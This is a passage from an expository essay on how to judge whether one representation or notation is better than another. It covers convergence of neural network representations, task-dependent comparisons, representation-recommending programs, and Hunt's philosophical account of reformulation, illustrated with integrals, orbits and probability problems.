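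Even real agreement between models may not come from learning about the world. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that language models with random weights had an average similarity of 0.864, compared with 0.612 for trained ones. The random models have learned nothing, so their similarity must come from their shared design or from the measure. Gröger and colleagues found that measures like this one, which compare whole layouts, can give high scores by chance, so the figures don't show how much of the similarity is due to design.

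*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, though it notes the measures are inconsistent. The evidence seems strong for broad categories and close neighbours, but it is weak for the claim that one best representation exists. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects to inferring a single underlying reality from convergence, and suggests that a stronger version of the convergence hypothesis would need to analyse what representations do in tasks. Networks trained on similar data could also share weaknesses.

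### Scoring a form on a mix of tasks

The direct way to test whether a representation is general is to try it on many tasks. Huh and colleagues scored their vision models on the Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark, a collection of image tasks, and averaged the results. The average depends on which tasks the benchmark includes and how much weight each one gets.

A map and a distance table for fifty towns show how much the better representation can depend on the task. The table can be rebuilt from the map, and the map can be rebuilt from the table except for which way is north and whether it is a mirror image. Adding a town takes fifty new entries in the table and one dot on the map. Suppose finding a distance takes one step with the table and three with the map (measuring, reading the scale and multiplying). Suppose also that finding the town nearest to a given one takes three steps on the map.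 With the table, it means reading 49 entries.

| Towns added | Distances looked up | Nearest towns found | Steps with table | Steps with map | Better form |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0 | 55 | 16 | Map |
| 1 | 24 | 0 | 74 | 73 | Map |
| 1 | 25 | 0 | 75 | 76 | Table |
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 150 | 301 | Table |
| 1 | 100 | 5 | 395 | 316 | Map |

The forms, the reader and the work each task takes are the same in every row. Only the mix of tasks changes, and the better form changes twice. Reporting that one form is better on average would mean little without also reporting the mix.

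The number of training examples can also change which representation works better for a learning system. In Turgeman and Tirer's work, compressing a signal can help a classifier that has few examples. But if the compressed form leaves out something the task needs, it may do better than the original signal with 20 examples and worse with 20,000.

William Whitney and colleagues proposed in 2020 choosing a target level of error and counting how many examples a learner needs to reach it with each representation. This makes the comparison less dependent on the size of the available data set. But a strict target may rule out a compact representation that would be good enough in practice. Like usable information, the count also depends on the learner.

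### Choosing a form for each problem

Designers of notations for people usually can't test them on hundreds of tasks, so some use checklists. With Thomas Green's Cognitive Dimensions framework, for example, designers consider whether a notation is consistent and whether it requires hard mental operations. *What Constitutes An Effective Representation?* (Cheng, 2016) lists 19 criteria, such as having one symbol for each concept and keeping related information close together.

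Cheng applies them to collisions. Suppose a 5 kg ball moving right at 2 m/s meets a 3 kg ball moving left at 2 m/s, and they bounce without losing energy. Textbooks find the final velocities by solving two simultaneous equations, one of which contains squared velocities. In 1669, Christiaan Huygens and Christopher Wren presented a diagram in which completing a parallelogram gives the answer: the first ball moves left at 1 m/s and the second moves right at 3 m/s. The diagram also shows that the balls separate at the speed they approached, 4 m/s. This is hard to see in the equations, but they make the formula for energy clearer than the diagram does.

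A checklist can reveal such differences, but not how much each one should count. Raggi and colleagues add that people apply checklists subjectively and can't use them to predict how much effort one notation will take compared with another. Cheng doubts that a single answer to the title question is possible or even appropriate.

The rep2rep project, which Raggi works on, instead tries to recommend a representation for a particular problem and user. A person describes the problem and the available kinds of representation, and the program looks for correspondences between them. *Automating representation change across domains for reasoning* (Stockdill, 2022) illustrates this with the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to n. Dots correspond to numbers, and stacking rows of dots corresponds to adding. Stacked rows of 1 to n dots form a triangle, and two of these triangles make a rectangle of n by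 n + 1 dots, so the sum is n(n + 1)/2.

The program scores each kind of representation by how strongly its parts correspond to the important parts of the problem. It also estimates the effort of reading the representation and working through a known solution. Novices can't tell which parts matter, so the program gives the parts more equal weight for them. A part with importance 0.2 counts as 0.33 for an expert and 0.87 for a novice.

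Raggi and colleagues tried this on a medical problem. A disease affects 4% of people, and a test is right for 95% of those who have it and 90% of those who don't. Someone who tests positive has about a 28% chance of having the disease. The table gives the estimated effort of solving the problem in four forms. The numbers are relative, so they can be compared only within a column.

| Form | Expert | Average student | Novice |
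|---|---|---|---|
| Probability formulas | 39.4 | 51.5 | 73 |
| Areas of rectangles | 77.5 | 59.9 | 35.2 |
| Table of probabilities | 84 | 106.3 | 128 |
| Plain English | 89.6 | 112 | 134 |

The program recommends formulas to experts and average students, and areas to novices. Eleven researchers and doctoral students who often work with mathematics ranked the forms in the same order as the program for experts and average students. They agreed with the program that areas were best for novices, but ranked formulas last rather than second. Raggi and colleagues suggest that the program doesn't yet account for how unfamiliar formulas would be to novices.

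This supports recommending different forms to different people, but it is a small test. The researchers set most of the program's numbers from their own expertise, and they surveyed people about what would suit novices instead of watching novices solve the problem. The program also needs a solution in advance, which is reasonable for a teacher choosing an explanation but not for someone facing a new problem.

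*Steps Towards A Theory of Representation Design* (Van Baalen, 1989) describes a program that takes a logic puzzle written as ordinary logical statements and designs a new representation for it. In one puzzle about a family, R is Q's only child and S is Q's grandchild. The program creates a structure that links each couple to their set of children. When it combines the two facts in this structure, S becomes R's child without a separate proof.

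The program has less to search because the new structure can express fewer situations than logic can. Van Baalen reports that the resulting programs very efficiently solved puzzles that are typically very difficult for general theorem provers. As in knowledge compilation, a general language describes the problem and a specialised form is used for reasoning. The structure for couples would be useless for a puzzle about seating plans, but the program can return to the logical statements and design another one. Van Baalen tested it on only a few puzzles, and it sometimes had to ask the user for facts that people take for granted, such as that if N is married to P, P is married to N.

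## Whether a better form is worth more than the effort it saves

The better forms discussed so far mostly helped people or programs solve problems, but people also reformulate problems they have already solved. Physicists have at least five ways of writing classical mechanics, and mathematicians keep looking for new proofs of old theorems. Hunt (2022), in *Symmetry and Reformulation*, asks what they gain, since one method that works is enough to solve the problem.

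Hunt illustrates the question with a puzzle. Two trains start 50 miles apart and head towards each other, each travelling at 25 miles per hour. A bird flies back and forth between them at 100 miles per hour until they meet. To find how far it flies, we can add up the infinite series of its trips, or we can notice that the trains meet after an hour, so the bird flies 100 miles.

Hunt considers three main answers to the question of what the second solution adds. According to instrumentalism, it is only a better tool, one that is quicker, leaves fewer chances for mistakes, and may work on other problems. According to fundamentalism, a view Hunt draws from the philosophers David Lewis and Ted Sider, a better formulation describes reality in more fundamental terms. Sider thinks that someone who calls emeralds "grue" is a worse inquirer than someone who calls them green, even if both say only true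 things, because "grue" doesn't match a real division in nature.

Hunt's own view, conceptualism, is that a reformulation is significant when it changes what we need to know to solve the problem. The quick solution shows that we don't need to know the length of any single trip, because the bird's speed and flying time are enough. For Hunt, learning this is an intellectual gain in itself, even if saving time doesn't matter.

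### One integral, two solutions

Suppose we want the integral of x² sin x from −1 to 1, which is the area between the curve and the horizontal axis, counting area below the axis as negative. The usual method is to find an antiderivative, a function whose slope at every point is x² sin x. Integrating by parts twice gives

F(x) = 2x sin x + (2 − x²) cos x.

The integral is F(1) − F(−1). Both terms equal 2 sin 1 + cos 1, or about 2.223, so the answer is 0.

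For the second solution, we replace x with −x and get (−x)² sin(−x) = −x² sin x. A function that changes sign in this way is called odd. Every piece of area to the right of zero has a matching piece to the left with the opposite sign, so the integral is 0.

The second solution is much quicker, and an instrumentalist would see no other advantage in it. A conceptualist would add that it shows we only need to know that the function is odd and has an integral. The same reasoning therefore works for sin(x³), whose antiderivative can't be written in terms of standard functions. The first solution needs more information, but it also gives the integral from 0 to 1, which is about 0.223. Knowing that the function is odd doesn't help with that.

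Now suppose someone rewrites the problem with t in place of x. Every step of either solution has an exact counterpart and requires the same knowledge. Hunt calls such a change a trivial notational variant. A more contentious example comes from relativity, where some physicists give time a plus sign and space minus signs, and others do the reverse. According to a textbook Hunt quotes, some physicists treat the choice with "almost religious conviction". People work faster with the signs they are used to, but both conventions lead to the same solutions by the same steps.

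Hunt uses this to argue against the simplest form of instrumentalism, which says that a reformulation is valuable because it is convenient. Trivial changes can be very convenient, and what people find convenient depends on their training. This is a good objection to counting convenience alone, but Simon's version of instrumentalism is harder to dismiss. Larkin and Simon's step count for the pulley problem doesn't depend on anyone's taste, and swapping one letter for another wouldn't change it. An instrumentalist who counts steps can therefore distinguish the quick integral from the change of letter without relying on Hunt's account.

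### Two ways to follow a planet

In the integral, one solution needs less information than the other. Hunt (2020), in *Understanding & Equivalent Reformulations*, discusses a harder case from physics, in which two formulations describe exactly the same facts. A planet moving around the Sun shows the difference. Let r be its distance from the Sun, θ its angle, m its mass and V(r) its potential energy. A dot means a rate of change. The Lagrangian formulation starts from the kinetic energy minus the potential energy:

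L = ½m(ṙ² + r²θ̇²) − V(r).

The angle itself doesn't appear in the formula, because the Sun's pull depends only on distance, so the angular momentum, p = mr²θ̇, never changes. But θ̇ does change, because the planet turns faster when it is closer to the Sun. Since θ̇ is still in the formula, we still have two motions to follow.

The Hamiltonian formulation uses the total energy and replaces velocities with momenta:

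H = pᵣ²/2m + p²/(2mr²) + V(r), where pᵣ = mṙ.

Here p is constant, so we can substitute its value and ignore the angle. That leaves a problem about one distance changing over time, and a single integral then gives the angle.

The difference is real but smaller than Hunt's description suggests. A physicist who starts from L can write out the equations of motion and then replace θ̇ with p/(mr²), which leads to the same problem about one distance. Making this replacement in L itself reverses the sign of one term and gives the wrong orbit. The two formulations therefore differ in when the physicist can safely stop tracking the angle.

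Hunt uses the case against Kareem Khalifa, who argues that understanding why something happens comes down to knowing its explanation. If an explanation consists of facts about the world, both formulations give the same explanation but organise it differently, and so provide different understanding. Khalifa could reply that the organisation is part of the explanation. Hunt also points out that a person can understand one formulation without understanding the other. That is weak evidence by itself, because a person can also understand an English sentence but not its German translation. The mismatch between the steps of the two solutions matters more.

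The planet is also a difficult case for fundamentalism. Both formulations predict the same orbit, so no observation could show which is closer to the basic structure of the world. Hunt adds that in physics, making one fundamental property obvious often hides another, which is the same trade-off Marr described. This gives some reason to doubt that physicists will ever find a single language that shows everything fundamental at once.

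### Whether an unlimited reasoner would gain anything

Blackwell's theorem implies that a reasoner without computational limits does equally well with any two equivalent forms. Hunt agrees that someone who saw every logical consequence at once would not need to reformulate anything. This seems to support instrumentalism, because if only limited reasoners benefit from a better form, the benefit may just be a way around their limits.

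Hunt replies that someone who already knew every physical fact would have no need to do experiments either, but that this doesn't make experiments a mere convenience for the rest of us. In the case of the integral, the unlimited reasoner already knows that being odd is enough, while we have to find out. On this account we gain a piece of knowledge, and the unlimited reasoner gains nothing only because they already have it.

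Hunt also separates this knowledge from speed. We learn something about a problem when we find out how few steps a solution needs, even if we never use the shorter method. Running the same program on a faster computer only gives the answer sooner.

It is harder to show that such knowledge is a goal of science and not a means to other goals. Hunt argues that science aims to solve every possible problem in its subject, including problems where the usual information is missing. Suppose we want the electric flux out of a charged ball, which measures how much of its electric field passes through the surface. One method calculates the field at each point on the surface from the position of every charge. Another, Gauss's law, only divides the total charge by a constant. If the instrument that locates the charges breaks and nobody can ever repair it, only the second method still works. Hunt therefore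 considers finding such alternatives part of scientific success.

An instrumentalist can accept all of this and consider the second method useful only as a backup. The argument is also strongest where the first method might fail. It gives us less reason to want a second solution for x² sin x, whose formula we have and can always integrate.

### Trivial for which task?

Hunt treats two formulations as trivial variants if someone using one would plan the same steps, in the same situations, as someone using the other. Hunt accepts that the same two notations can be trivial variants for one task but significantly different for another. For example, 0.04 and 4/100 work equally well for deciding whether a share is below 5%, because either takes one multiplication by 100. But if we want to say how many people in a thousand have a disease, 6/1000 already gives the answer, while 0.006 has to be converted.

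Hunt considers the choice between "1 in 500 people died" and "0.2% of people died" trivial for judging a risk, although the first sounds worse. Switching from percentages to counts in the breast cancer problem is significant by Hunt's test, because a reader who has the counts doesn't need to know what share of women have cancer.

The test becomes uncertain when the difference is very small. Waszek's example is Descartes, who sometimes grouped the terms of a coefficient with vertical brackets instead of parentheses. This doesn't affect the reasoning about an equation, so Waszek treats it as a trivial variant in Hunt's sense. But if the terms are numbers, they are already in a column for adding, which Waszek classes as a practical advantage. It's hard to see how this differs in kind from the advantage of 6/1000, which also saves one routine step. If we describe the task in enough detail, almost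 any change of notation could count as significant. Waszek notes that two notations are very rarely equivalent for every plan someone might use them in.

So we can't draw the line without naming a task, which means that conceptualism doesn't rank notations in general. Usable information and Elga and Rayo's access tables have the same limitation, and they are still useful.

The test doesn't rank representations for a single task either. Hunt compares methods for multiplying 16 by 21. With Arabic numerals, it is enough to know the 100 products of single digits and how to add. With Roman numerals, a method for numbers of this size uses 49 products of symbols and seven rules for trading symbols. The methods require different knowledge, so changing from one to the other is significant in either direction. By the same test, someone who knows the quick solution to the bird puzzle gains something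 by learning the slow one.

Hunt therefore needs a second idea to say that one formulation gives better understanding. In Hunt's view, someone who makes this judgment is expressing an intellectual preference for the formulation, not reporting a further fact about it. This is a weakness if we want to know why a *better* form is worth having, because conceptualism explains how two forms differ more convincingly than it explains why one is better.

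### What an instrumentalist can say about understanding

An instrumentalist can accept that reformulations improve understanding and say that we value understanding for what it lets us do next, such as noticing mistakes or adapting a method to a new problem. Some of these benefits take a long time to appear. *Between Laws and Models* describes reformulation as a way to develop a theory without adding to its content. It also points out that some equivalent formulations of quantum theory are no longer equally good when physicists extend them to relativity, where the Heisenberg picture and the path-integral formulation do better than their counterparts.

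Hunt replies that if one formulation extends further than another, the two must already differ in how they solve individual problems, and such later successes are symptoms of that difference. That is probably true, but the difference needn't have any value apart from the successes it leads to.

To separate the two views, we need reformulations that save no effort. Hunt suggests Cauchy's integral formula, which shows that the values of a smooth function of complex numbers around a closed loop determine its value at every point inside. Anyone with a formula for the function would calculate the value directly, but Hunt thinks it is significant that the values on the loop are enough, whether or not the result is useful. The example isn't decisive, because Cauchy's formula has many other uses, and an instrumentalist can say that people admire it for those uses.

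The prime number theorem is a better test of whether a form is worth more than the effort it saves. Mathematicians already had a proof when Erdős and Selberg found a more intricate one without calculus, so the new proof saved no effort. An instrumentalist can still say that people hoped it would lead to new methods, but it is at least as natural to say that they wanted to know whether the theorem depended on calculus.

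If we think that knowledge of any kind is worth having for its own sake, it is easy to agree with Hunt, because knowing what a result depends on is also knowledge. Someone who values knowledge only for its uses will disagree, but they should then also doubt the value of knowing the age of a distant galaxy. It is therefore hard to defend the view that reformulations are valuable only for their uses without saying the same of all knowledge.

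### Single solutions and families of problems

Waszek explains the benefit of a notation by what it keeps people from attending to, and argues that this account is compatible with Hunt's because the two explain different things. Hunt compares two solutions to one problem and asks what each depends on, while Waszek asks why a notation makes a whole family of problems easier to solve.

When geometers use algebra, for example, each problem leads to its own equation and its own series of steps, so Hunt's comparison has to start again each time. But the solutions all include steps that concern only the lengths of lines. Waszek's account is about this common feature. Because of it, the solver knows where to look before there is any solution to compare. With the integral, too, each function needs its own check that it is odd, but everyone who uses the method looks only at what happens when x becomes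 −x.

This argument is convincing about the two explanations, but the two philosophers still disagree about which gain matters more. Hunt thinks easier discovery is a by-product of knowing what a solution depends on. Waszek tries to explain easier discovery itself, and says it isn't obvious how Hunt's kind of knowledge would produce it. The prime number theorem suggests that neither gain guarantees the other. The proof that avoided calculus showed that the theorem doesn't depend on calculus, but that proof was probably harder to find.
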